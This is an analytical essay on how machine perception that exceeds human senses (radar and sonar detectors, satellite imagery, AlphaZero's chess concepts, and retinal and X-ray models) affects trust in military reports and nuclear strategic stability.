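# Machine perception beyond human senses and its consequences for military strategy

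## What it means for a machine to perceive what people cannot

Machine perception uses a sensor and a computer model to turn physical signals into a report about the world, such as "submarine, bearing 040". Armed forces use it to search the sea, watch for missile launches and sift satellite pictures for vehicles. Many of the reports concern things that no person can see or hear, so the officer who receives one often cannot check it by looking. Whether to believe the report is therefore a military question in itself. A state that can find its rival's hidden nuclear weapons may be tempted to destroy them, and the rival may act merely because it fears they have been found.

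Some writers on strategy hold that AI perceives parts of reality that people cannot observe. "Cannot observe" covers at least three situations, and people have very different means of checking the machine in each.

### Three senses of "cannot observe"

People cannot sense some signals at all, such as a radar echo or a small disturbance in the Earth's magnetic field. Infrasound, which is sound too low to hear, is an easy example because the physics is simple and the instruments are old. The human ear covers roughly 20 to 20,000 hertz (cycles per second), according to *Infrasound monitoring*, a page by the CTBTO, the organisation that watches for nuclear tests. A microbarometer, a gauge for minute changes in air pressure, records waves below that range. After the volcano Krakatoa erupted in 1883, instruments across the world recorded waves that circled the globe at least seven times. The CTBTO's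 own network, planned at 60 stations in 35 countries, uses such gauges to detect nuclear explosions in the atmosphere. Although a person cannot hear the explosion, they can read the trace, know how the gauge works and compare the trace with one from another station.

Other signals lie within human range but are too faint, too many or too scattered for anyone to pick out. People can read satellite photographs, for example, but there are too many to look at. The company Planet operates more than 150 shoebox-sized satellites. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, point out that these image the entire Earth every day at a resolution of four metres. For the land surface alone, that comes to some nine trillion pixels a day. Someone who looked at a new screenful every second, around the clock, would need more than seven weeks to get through one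 day's pictures. The US Army faces the same problem with HADES, a reconnaissance aircraft programme, and TITAN, a ground station that merges data from space, air and land. Klonowska and van der Maarel, in *Deep Sensing, the New Military AI?*, observe that people could never analyse such volumes in real time. The obstacle here is mostly labour, because once a model has picked out a frame, an analyst can see whether it shows a missile launcher or a barn. Faint signals are a little harder to check. A tone buried in sonar noise may emerge only after a computer has added up many minutes of sound, and the analyst must then check a plot of the sum because the tone itself is inaudible.

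Machines can also perceive patterns for which people have no concept. Models trained on photographs of the back of the eye can tell a man's eye from a woman's, a difference that eye doctors had not known about even though they look at such photographs every day. Looking harder does not help, because the whole image is already visible and nobody knows what to look for. Researchers can check the model's answers only against information from outside the photograph, in this case the sex recorded in the patient's file. A navy that applies a comparable model to a rival's submarines mostly has no such records, and that matters more for strategy than the strangeness of the pattern.

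A single military report can involve all of this. For example, a model may pick out one radio echo among millions by a pattern that nobody could describe.

### From echo to decision

Suppose a coastal radar is searching for a small boat in a rough sea. The physical signal is a radio pulse that bounces off both the hull and the waves. Engineers call the unwanted echoes from the waves clutter. The sensor, an antenna with a receiver, turns the returning energy into numbers. A technician can check this much thoroughly by pointing the radar at a buoy in a known position or by measuring the receiver's own noise.

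The computer then sorts the echoes into a grid called the range-Doppler map, in which each cell holds the strength of the echo from one distance and one speed towards or away from the radar. The grid looks nothing like the sea, but the arithmetic behind it is fixed and public, so two engineers who start from the same numbers get the same map.

Something must now settle which cells count as a boat. The classical answer is the constant false-alarm rate detector, or CFAR. *Super-Resolution of Range-Doppler Maps* (2026) describes the principle: the detector compares the power in each cell with a threshold that adapts to the surrounding interference, so as to catch as many targets as possible while holding false alarms to a chosen level. In the simplest version the computer averages N neighbouring cells and multiplies the average by a factor α:

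threshold = α × (average power of the N neighbours), where α = N(F^(−1/N) − 1)

F is the false-alarm probability the designer has chosen. With 16 neighbours and one false alarm allowed per million cells, α is about 22, so a cell counts as a detection if its echo is at least 22 times as strong as the average of those neighbours. An officer who doubts a report can have someone look up the cell and redo the calculation. The formula assumes the statistics of plain receiver noise. Breaking waves produce strong spikes more often than such noise does, so a rough sea can push false alarms well above the chosen level, but an engineer can then identify which assumption failed.

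The developers of a learned detector instead collect many examples of echoes labelled "boat" or "no boat", and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels. Nobody writes down the criterion for detecting a boat, and reading the numbers afterwards does not reveal it. Synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from echoes gathered along a flight path or orbit, has undergone the same change. The survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) traces its move from detection thresholds with an explicit statistical basis to features learned from data. Engineers had good reason to make this change, because learned detectors have outperformed conventional ones in complex scenes, as *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) notes.

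At this step, a person can check the model's record of right and wrong answers but mostly can't check its reasoning. Research on interpretability, the study of which features of an input produced an output and why, sometimes gives partial answers. Compiling a record requires cases in which somebody knows the truth. *CT-CFAR* (2025), which proposes an improved classical detector, lists three problems with competing learned detectors: too little training data, expensive labels, and limited success on data unlike the training set.

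These troubles get worse after deployment, because clutter changes with the weather and nobody labels the new echoes. *Label-Free Performance Estimation* addresses this problem and reviews some existing workarounds. One takes the model's average confidence as an estimate of its accuracy, which is little use if the model is confidently wrong. Another runs two detectors and counts how often they disagree. This count misses errors that both make in the same way, so the estimate can be too favourable. Two models trained on similar data may well share many errors.

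The next step is a report, such as "small vessel, bearing 040, nine kilometres, confidence 0.93". It leaves out almost everything from the earlier steps. The 0.93 is also a model output, and it can be read as the share of such reports that are true only if someone has tested that the two match. A person can still check the report with a camera, a patrol boat or a second kind of sensor.

The last step is the human decision to send the boat, wait or shoot. How carefully people check the machine's report depends on their time and temperament. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, links automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's report without adequate checking, to overconfidence. Users who see a technology as a complete solution become less likely to look for its errors. Having a human make the final decision is therefore a weak safeguard.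 Even if the antenna works and the map is correct, that person may have no independent way to judge whether the machine was right to identify something on the map as a boat.

### What is old and what is new

Most of this chain has been around for decades. Radar and sonar extended the senses long before neural networks, and satellites with infrared sensors detect the hot exhaust of ballistic missiles. Operators have always had to act on traces and blips. Klonowska and van der Maarel similarly note, of the current fashion for "deep sensing", that military sensors are not new but rely increasingly on AI to filter what they collect, and that talk of mere "sensing" tends to hide this reliance.

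The new element is that the machine learns its criterion. Horowitz separates rule-based systems, which follow complicated if/then instructions, from machine learning, which works from patterns in data. Rule-based systems are not safe either. Horowitz notes that the Soviet warning system that falsely showed an American missile attack in 1983 used no machine learning. But an engineer can at least work out in advance which inputs should fool a written rule, whereas the inputs that fool a learned model have to be found by trial.

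Missile warning is probably the hardest case for such trials. Horowitz observes that no large dataset of nuclear attacks exists, so developers would have to train a warning model on simulated ones. Testing is limited in the same way, because a good score on simulated attacks is evidence about real attacks only to the extent that the simulation resembles them, and nobody has a real attack to compare it with.

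### How likely a report is to be true

The value of a system's report that it has found a target depends on three quantities. The detection probability, d, is the share of real targets that the system reports. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of non-targets that it reports as targets. The base rate, p, is how common real targets are among everything the system examines. The first two depend on the detector and the conditions it operates in, but improving the detector does not change the base rate.

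None of these is what the officer wants to know, which is the chance that this particular report is true. Bayes' rule supplies it. Out of all the objects examined, a share p are targets, and the system reports d of those, which gives true reports in the proportion p × d. The remaining share, 1 − p, are not targets, and the system reports f of those, which gives false reports in the proportion (1 − p) × f. The chance that a report is true is the true reports divided by all the reports:

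P(target, given a report) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

When targets are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct detections. If one object in a thousand is a target, a detector that catches 90 per cent of targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other objects is right in about one report out of twelve. People who hear "90 per cent" tend to expect far more of the reports to be right.

The same rule is easier to use with odds: the odds that a report is true equal the odds of a target beforehand, p/(1 − p), multiplied by d/f. So lowering the false-alarm rate usually increases trust in a report more than raising the detection probability does. In the example, perfect detection would raise the chance that a report is true from about 8 to 9 per cent, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 15 per cent.

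A second sensor multiplies the odds again by its own d/f. If it is as good as the first, and both report the object, the chance of a real target rises from one in twelve to nearly nine in ten. However, requiring both to report means that the pair catches only 81 per cent of targets. The multiplication also holds only if the two sensors err for unrelated reasons, and a painted decoy that fools one camera will probably fool the next. This is the case for independent confirmation, which requires a second sensor that works on a different physical principle to agree before anyone acts.

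Commanders rarely know all three numbers. Tests measure d and f only under test conditions. An opponent who puts out decoys changes the mix of objects that the system examines, and may also raise f. In a crisis, the dispute is often about p itself.

### The strategic terms

A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that can survive an enemy's first attack and be used to retaliate. It is intended to leave the enemy no reason to attack. The standard example is the SSBN, a nuclear-powered submarine that carries ballistic missiles. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) attribute the deterrent value of these submarines to the difficulty of detecting them in *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI. Truck-mounted missile launchers serve the same purpose on land by moving around.

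Counterforce is attack aimed at an enemy's weapons, above all nuclear ones, to limit or prevent retaliation. It depends on knowing where the weapons are, so better perception directly affects it. Fetter and Sankaran argue that several new technologies together could allow persistent tracking of submarines and mobile launchers, and that this would weaken deterrence. They also think the same technologies might help states deceive an attacker and get better warning, so the net effect is uncertain. In a crisis, a state that believes its retaliatory weapons are exposed has an incentive to fire them before the enemy can destroy them, which Borrie (2020), in *Strategic Technologies*, calls a "use it or lose it" dilemma. Strategic stability is the opposite condition, in which neither side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis.

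Technical predictability is how well a system's owner can anticipate what it will report in new conditions. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, says that an AI system should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand. The usual threat to technical predictability is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI weapons may misclassify targets under unfamiliar conditions. *AI in the Military Domain* (2025), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, adds that poor or biased data can make outcomes unpredictable.

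Strategic predictability is how well rivals can estimate each other's capabilities and likely actions. Borrie wants efforts to reduce nuclear risk to concentrate on it, because uncertainty about both feeds military competition. Low technical predictability makes these estimates harder. If a navy does not know how its detector will behave in an unfamiliar ocean, it cannot tell its rival even if it wants to, so the rival has to guess and may overestimate or underestimate the detector. Horowitz describes how people overestimate many technologies early on and later trust them less than they deserve. A government may therefore put its missiles on hair-trigger alert for fear of a detector that does not work, or leave its submarines exposed to one that does.

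## How strategists have framed the problem

The best-known version of the worry appears in *The Age of AI* (2021), by former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. They argue that machines now detect parts of reality that people miss, and that rival states will become harder to read as a result. They rely on the examples of an antibiotic and a chess program for the first claim, and on how the superpowers assessed each other during the Cold War for the second.

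### The argument of *The Age of AI*

Kissinger and colleagues start from Immanuel Kant's claim that people never experience the world directly, only a version that their minds have already filtered. For two centuries this hardly mattered in practice, since nobody had another version to compare. They think AI is beginning to supply one. Their main example is halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found with a neural network. Kissinger and colleagues write that the network detected "aspects of reality humans have not detected, or perhaps cannot detect".

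The book argues that most military strategy assumes a human opponent who behaves in ways familiar from experience. Gizmodo's *AI Could be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, an article on the book, points out that deterrence and disarmament both require each side to calculate what the other is thinking. A program that flies an aircraft or scans for targets has its own logic, which an opponent may be unable to understand or to mislead with the usual signals and feints. Even the owner may not know exactly how powerful the system is or what it will do.

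Gardels's sympathetic review of the book, *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, compares today's balance of power with that of the Cold War, when each superpower could count the other's warheads and launchers and check the total by surveillance. Nobody can measure the quality of an AI model that way. Leaders may not learn until a war whether they are ahead or behind, so each side builds for the worst case. The book adds that if governments decide only AI can find the patterns that reveal an enemy's capabilities and intentions, they may come to see handing it critical decisions as inevitable. It recommends that rivals talk regularly, agree on ways to gain time in a crisis, and leave the final decision on advanced weapons to people.

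The argument does not consistently distinguish machines that decide from machines that report. An aircraft that chooses its own manoeuvres does remove the human opponent from part of the fight, but a sonar model that reports a submarine to an admiral leaves the decisions to him. The rival still faces the admiral, with his habits and fears, and has lost only its idea of what he knows. That loss is serious but not new, since Germany fought the Second World War without discovering that the Allies were reading its Enigma messages. The Cold War was also less transparent than the comparison suggests, because arms control counted launchers but never measured how well either navy could hear the other's submarines. Williams, a US Air Force major, makes a related complaint in a review of *The Age of AI* for Strategic Studies Quarterly, finding that the book's historical examples never settle whether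 AI really differs from earlier inventions such as automatic weapons.

Some of what the book blames on opaque machines is therefore secrecy, which a government could end if it wanted to. Disclosure would not cure a government's own ignorance of what its system will do. The book attributes this ignorance to AI being "dynamic and emergent", yet it also explains that most systems learn first and then run with learning switched off, so a system that has passed its tests does not pick up new behaviour afterwards. The remaining source of unpredictability is distribution shift, because the sea or the enemy can still change from what the system was trained on.

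### Halicin: how the drug works and why the model chose it

In *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery*, Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) wanted a cheap way to search large chemical libraries. They tested 2,335 molecules, mostly approved drugs with some natural products, on *E. coli* and found that about 120 cut its growth by at least 80 per cent. They then trained a neural network to predict from a molecule's structure whether it would do the same. They ran the network on a library of 6,111 compounds that other researchers had studied as treatments for human diseases, removed those already in the training data, and tested the 99 it ranked highest. Fifty-one of these worked, compared with two of the 63 it ranked lowest.

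Halicin, until then a candidate diabetes drug, ranked 89th. The researchers, not the network, singled it out from the other 50. They wanted a molecule that was still in trials or at an earlier stage, looked unlike the training molecules, and had a low toxicity rating from a separate model.

According to Kissinger and colleagues, people could not say precisely why the antibiotic halicin worked even after its discovery. This conflates how halicin kills bacteria with how the network identified it. Stokes and colleagues explained how it kills bacteria, at least in outline, in the paper that reported the discovery. A bacterium maintains a difference in acidity across its membrane and draws energy from it, and halicin makes that difference collapse. The network contributed nothing to this explanation, because its training examples recorded only whether a molecule stopped bacterial growth.

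Nobody can fully explain why the network ranked halicin 89th, but its chemical structure offers some hints. On a standard scale of structural similarity from 0 to 1, halicin scores about 0.37 against an antiparasitic drug in the training set and about 0.21 against metronidazole, the most similar antibiotic there. But five other models that the team tried for comparison ranked it anywhere from 61st to 1,987th, so if the network had detected an aspect of reality, most of these closely related models had not.

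None of this mattered for the discovery. Anyone with a dish of bacteria can see whether a molecule stops them growing, and the only difficulty was that there were too many molecules to try. So "cannot detect" is wrong for halicin, because people could have detected its effect but had not looked.

The example also applies badly to war. Nearly half of the 99 top-ranked molecules were false alarms, each of which took the laboratory only a little work to rule out. A list of missile launchers with that error rate would be a poor basis for an attack. The laboratory also did not find out how many active molecules the network had missed, because it left the thousands in the middle of the ranking untested. That matters little to a chemist who has found one good drug, but an attacker who misses launchers leaves the enemy able to fire back.

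### AlphaZero and the word "cannot"

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It is a better candidate for having knowledge that people lack, because it beats them even though they have refined their ideas about chess for centuries. Much of what it learned is familiar, though. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, examined the network and found many strong correspondences with human chess concepts, none of which were present before training.

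Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for the rest and tried to teach it to people. When AlphaZero considers a position, each layer of its network holds a long list of numbers. The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the space of those numbers. To find one, they took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a line that it had considered and rated lower, and looked for a vector v with few non-zero entries such that

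v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every move t

Here z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the network's numbers after t moves of the preferred and rejected plans. The inequality means that the preferred plan shows at least as much of the concept as the rejected one at each step. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

Many vectors found like this capture a familiar idea or a quirk of one position, so the team filtered them. It took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program's choice of move in fewer than a fifth of the relevant positions, trained it on examples of the concept, and checked whether it improved on new ones. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The team then kept a vector only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the rest. Counting independent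 directions gives a rough idea of how much is new. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and grandmasters' games 7,857, a surplus of about 5 per cent, though the count does not measure how much the extra directions matter.

Four grandmasters, all past or present holders of world championship titles, then worked through puzzles built on the surviving concepts. They first attempted a set unaided, next studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. No one told them at any stage which concept a puzzle illustrated. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

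| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The share of correct answers rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems right for a study of four people. There was no comparison group, so easier puzzles in the second set could explain some of the gain. The grandmasters may also have learned a general habit of trying odd-looking moves rather than the concepts themselves.

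In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero puts it on g5 first and retreats to e3 only after a black pawn attacks it. This seemingly pointless detour draws the pawn to h6, which weakens the black king's shelter. A few moves later White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, nine points for six by the usual count, and continues developing. White is better only because the pawn is on h6, and would otherwise be lost. Chess players already knew each of these ideas, but the combination was new. The grandmaster who studied this concept called one such idea "not natural" but improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two.

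This somewhat weakens the claim of "cannot". In a 2023 preprint of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues described AlphaZero's extra knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". They were wise to drop the phrase from the journal abstract, because the experiment can't show that all of this knowledge is teachable. The researchers kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, so they tested people only on the teachable part of what AlphaZero knows. They also couldn't put the concepts neatly into words, and the grandmasters learned them from examples.

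Chess also suits this sort of teaching unusually well, because the rules are fixed and a program far stronger than any person can check the answers. Someone who wanted to teach officers what a submarine detector had learned would need recordings for which it was known whether a submarine was present. They would also have to be sure that the detector had learned something about submarines and not about, say, the weather on the days the recordings were made. Still, the experiment shows that even top experts can learn to see something none of them had seen before, so a navy with a puzzling detector has reason to try to learn from it before deciding that it can't be understood.

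### Opponents without human minds

Kenneth Payne, who studies political psychology and strategy, gives a different view of the book's other claim, that opponents will become unreadable. In *Will machines make strategy?*, an essay for Engelsberg Ideas, he recalls the 2016 match in which the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Lee learned nothing from watching the person opposite him, who was only placing the machine's stones. AlphaGo won by memory and search, without reading Lee's mind. Payne argues that this approach works in Go but mostly fails in strategy, where success depends on judging what other people want.

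Payne thinks language models are changing that. Human language carries a good deal of human psychology, and a model trained on it absorbs some. He asked one model, whose training data ended in the summer of 2021, whether Russia would invade Ukraine. In nine of ten runs it answered "likely", which in British intelligence assessments means roughly 60 to 79 per cent, and it cited Vladimir Putin's secrecy and sensitivity to slights. The result is only suggestive, because Payne knew the outcome when he chose the question, ten runs of one model are not ten independent opinions, and Russia had already massed troops near Ukraine that spring. He reports no matching test on crises that ended without a war, so his result does not show how often such a model would raise a false alarm.

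If Payne is right, the worry in *The Age of AI* partly reverses. A leader may find the other side's machine hard to understand, while the machine may be rather good at inferring his intentions. Some of these machines may also be less alien than AlphaGo was, because they learned from human writing. But a language model that discusses Putin's character has not sensed anything, so it cannot establish whether a sonar report is true. Payne's argument applies to the next stage, when a government asks what its rival meant by sending the submarine.

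Ben Zweibelson, a theorist of military design, goes further than either and considers wars that people could no longer understand. There isn't enough evidence to tell whether this could happen. The fact that the grandmasters did learn is slight evidence against it, but they had time to think about each position, and a general may not.

A commander could still have good reason to act on advice whose reasoning he cannot follow. Kissinger and colleagues observe that athletes and parents cannot explain much of what they know, and that societies handle this by testing and certifying people, an approach they would extend to AI. Navies have long trusted a sonar operator with a good ear because of his track record rather than his explanations. This is sensible, but it requires a track record, which doesn't exist for many of the most important reports.

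### Context, data and institutions

Johnson (2022) argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* that detecting things reliably would not amount to understanding them. The OODA loop, for "observe, orient, decide, act", is a model of decision-making devised by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. Johnson thinks the neglected second step matters most, whereas soldiers tend to cite the loop as a case for being faster than the enemy. Orientation is the mixture of experience, culture and expectation that gives an observation its meaning and guides what people look for next. A machine can accurately report that three submarines have left port, but sonar would pick up the same signals whether they were fleeing a feared attack, preparing one or keeping to a training schedule. Somebody must still judge which explanation is right.

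Skynet, an American surveillance programme revealed in 2015 by documents Edward Snowden leaked, used machine learning to search mobile-phone records for people who travelled and used their phones like al-Qaeda couriers. It gave a very high score to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and the documents list him as a member of al-Qaeda. His phone may well have moved much as a courier's would, in which case Skynet detected a real pattern and people misinterpreted it. The way the documents present his movements probably made that mistake easier. Software drew them from signals that no eye can detect, but as coloured lines on a map they look like something an observer saw.

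Like Horowitz, Johnson points to the shortage of nuclear data, and he adds that people can at least guess at an explanation for something new. His contrast between war and the narrow games at which computers do well is now dated, because Meta's program Cicero has since won at Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and deception. Cicero negotiated in ordinary language with people online who, Payne reports, apparently did not notice that they were dealing with a machine. But even a more capable model would have few nuclear crises to learn from.

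Lindsay (2023) argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that military AI is limited less by the technology than by the conditions in which it is used. Companies that succeed with AI have plentiful data, many chances to practise and settled law, whereas wars are rare and confused, and nobody enforces the rules. Lindsay cites the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for an automated shield against ballistic missiles. David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned from its panel on computing and published his reasons. He argued that the software would have to tell warheads from decoys, although nobody could be certain beforehand how either would behave, and no one could test it in realistic conditions. Programmers had made other military software reliable by repairing it in the field, and Parnas mentioned debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam, but a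 missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

Parnas was criticising rules that programmers write by hand. A learned detector avoids part of his objection, because nobody has to specify in advance what an enemy warhead looks like. But it has to be trained on examples of one, so the same assumption about what a warhead looks like is built into the training data. An enemy who changes something on the day of the attack can defeat either kind of detector.

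Lindsay expects military AI to be most useful where institutions have already made life regular. Peacetime surveillance is regular. Submarines use the same ports for years and satellites pass over the same garrisons every day, so machine perception systems have many examples of routine behaviour to learn from, but few of how those forces behave when they expect an attack. A military could come to trust a detector over a decade of quiet patrols and then find that it performs much worse in the first week of a crisis, when the other side's submarines change their routes and its commanders start using tricks they had kept back.

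### Questions the theory leaves to evidence

None of these writers tests a military sensor, and several of their disagreements, including the one about who benefits, depend on facts about sensors. For example, Lieber and Press expect better sensors to make counterforce more feasible, while Geist expects deception to benefit as well. The same detector can serve an attacker hunting submarines or a defender watching for a raid, but their requirements differ. Suppose a detector finds each submarine with probability 0.9, independently of the others. An attacker who must find all ten boats of a fleet succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. A defender who needs to notice only one of ten approaching boats has a 97 per cent chance even if the detector finds each with probability 0.3. This favours the defender, but boats of one class sound alike, so a method that exposes one may expose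 the rest, and a defender who reacts to a single detection will also react to false alarms.

People can check a machine's report in some cases but not in others. Tests on bacteria confirmed that halicin worked, and the score of a game shows whether AlphaZero played well. At sea, independent confirmation is useful only if it arrives before the decision is made. Looking at the same output again doesn't provide that confirmation, because analysts who return to Skynet's map will find the same lines on it.

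Evidence about what rivals believe is the hardest to find. A navy can test its detector on its own submarines, but its rival can only watch budgets, exercises and published research. Publishing the test results might calm a rival who fears the detector more than it should, but it would also show that rival how its submarines could avoid detection. The rival also cannot use Schut and colleagues' method, which required access to the inside of AlphaZero's network. DeepMind does not share AlphaZero's code even with other chess researchers.

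## Reading sex and race from medical scans

Medicine is a good place to test whether models extract information that experts do not see, because hospitals keep large collections of images along with records to check the answers against. In the best-known results, now several years old, models identified a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and a patient's race from an X-ray. Researchers have since found some of the cues, but these do not fully explain what the models can do.

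### Sex in a photograph of the eye

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) at Google and its sister company Verily wanted to estimate the risk of heart disease from retinal photographs. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, published in a journal in 2018, describes how they used photographs from 284,335 patients. Some were British volunteers, but most had attended clinics that screen for diabetic eye disease. The team trained a neural network with 22 million parameters to predict seven items in each patient's record, including age, blood pressure, smoking and sex.

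They then tested the network on 12,026 new patients from the British group and 999 from the clinics. For sex, it scored an AUC of 0.97 in both. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen man's photograph a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman's. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. If the scores of men and women form two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.97 corresponds to sorting about 91 per cent of photographs correctly, not the 97 per cent that people often assume.

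The network did less well on other items. Its age estimates for the British group were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years if everyone were assigned the average age. Its estimates of body-mass index (weight divided by the square of height) were barely better than assigning everyone the average.

Three years later Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out, in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, that nobody had yet replicated the result for sex. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) came close in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs*. These clinicians built a model without writing code, using 84,743 photographs from the same British collection. A review, *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, gives the model's AUC as 0.93 and its accuracy as 86.5 per cent, falling to 78.6 per cent on photographs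 from elsewhere. In that outside set, accuracy was 85.4 per cent for healthy eyes but 69.4 per cent when disease affected the fovea, the small pit that gives the sharpest vision, a drop of nearly half the model's margin over guessing.

Eye doctors did about as well at this task as they would have by guessing. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, showed 26 ophthalmologists 100 pairs of photographs, each with one man's eye and one woman's, and asked which was the man's. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6 per cent of the time, and 31 people with no experience of such images were right 52.0 per cent of the time. AUC measures how often a classifier would choose correctly within such pairs, so the doctors' result is comparable to an AUC of 0.52.

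### What a heatmap leaves out

Researchers usually investigate such a model with a saliency map, or heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that contributed most to the answer. Poplin and colleagues gave three ophthalmologists 100 heatmaps for each predicted item without telling them what the maps were meant to explain. For sex, the doctors agreed that 78 per cent of the maps highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and 71 per cent highlighted the blood vessels. Half also highlighted areas that matched no particular feature. The team had trained smaller, weaker networks to produce the maps, rather than using the network that scored 0.97.

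The arithmetic of Grad-CAM, the method that Delavari and colleagues used, shows what a heatmap loses. The last image-processing layer of a network holds a stack of coarse grids. Grid A_k records how strongly the k-th learned pattern appears at each place in the picture. Grad-CAM works out a weight w_k for each pattern, which is roughly how much the "male" score would rise if that pattern were slightly stronger. The heat at row i and column j is then

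heat(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k w_k · A_k(i, j))

The sum runs over all the patterns, so the result shows where patterns were detected but not which ones. If the optic disc is bright in the result, the cause could be its size, its colour, the sharpness of its edge or the vessels that cross it. Undoing the sum does not help much, because it leaves the researcher with hundreds of unlabelled grids. An officer who sees a bright patch on a sonar plot has the same problem, and may settle on whatever explanation seems likely.

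In *Interpretable gender classification from retinal fundus images using BagNets*, Ilanchezian, Kobak and colleagues used a network designed to be easier to interpret. It scores small patches of the image separately and then combines the scores, so they could see exactly which patches counted. The optic disc supplied most of the evidence for men, and the macula, the central part of the retina, supplied most of the evidence for women. But they still could not say what about the disc indicated that an eye was a man's.

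Feature-based methods alter a scan to show which attributes influence a classifier. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) introduced a procedure in which a generative model, StylEx, produces versions of a scan that differ in one such attribute. A panel of medical, technical and social experts then works out what the attribute is and why it might matter.

The procedure depends on precise edits. If an edit changes several things and the model's answer flips, researchers can't tell which change was responsible. *TACE* (2024) criticizes StylEx for often changing the shape of the organ itself. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports that when researchers edit a chest X-ray to change the patient's apparent race, a standard method often strengthens signs of disease as well. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) argues that in cross-sectional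 scans of the retina, even a small edit may alter the subtle features that identify a person.

### Finding the cues and teaching them

Delavari and colleagues accepted these limits and used the pictures only as a source of guesses. They trained a network on a few thousand photographs of healthy eyes, then used software to alter images to raise the network's "male" or "female" score. The "male" versions acquired extra tubes resembling blood vessels and a sharper optic disc. The team used these changes and the heatmaps to draw up 14 guesses they could test by measuring real photographs.

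Nine of the 14 held up on 100 new images, and five of those held up on another 400, after a correction for testing several at once. In men, the area around the optic disc is darker, and the vessels have a greater total length, more branches and more junctions, and cover more of the upper outer quarter of the retina. Four of these five differences measure the same network of vessels, so there are probably fewer than five independent cues. The size of the optic disc, a natural guess from the heatmaps, held up on the first set of images but not on the second.

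The ophthalmologists then had about 15 minutes of training, with a short presentation on the differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback. They got about 74 per cent of the practice pairs right. In a second test, without feedback, they did significantly better than before the training. As with AlphaZero's chess concepts, experts could learn something none of them had known, and this time the researchers could put it into words.

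The title of a 2024 news item about the work from VCHRI, a Vancouver research institute, is too strong: *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference*. The measurements show that men's and women's eyes differ, but they don't prove that the network relied on those differences. The network was also much weaker than Google's, with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on its two test sets, so the five cues may be only a small part of what Google's network used.

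In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) started instead with features that people can already name. Their 42 measurements of colour, vessel angles and disc shape together identify sex with 80.4 per cent accuracy in people over 40. Women's discs are more oval, their vessels run closer to the fovea, and the area around the disc is greener. Yamashita and colleagues compare their accuracy with 97 per cent for AI and say that the deciding features remain elusive. But the 97 per cent figure is Google's AUC, and compared with an AI accuracy of about 91 per cent, the gap is closer to ten points than seventeen.

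### Race in an X-ray

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They define race as a social category, not a biological one, which makes the result more surprising. The networks scored AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from three American collections, and at least 0.91 when trained on one collection and tested on another. Networks could also predict race from CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck. An earlier study of 1,296 chest X-rays by Jabbour and colleagues had reached an AUC of only 0.66, which Gichoya and colleagues think may be due to how that team trained its model.

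Gichoya and colleagues did not test whether radiologists could identify race from the scans. They rely on a widespread belief in the profession that this is almost impossible, so the evidence about human ability is weaker than it is for the retina.

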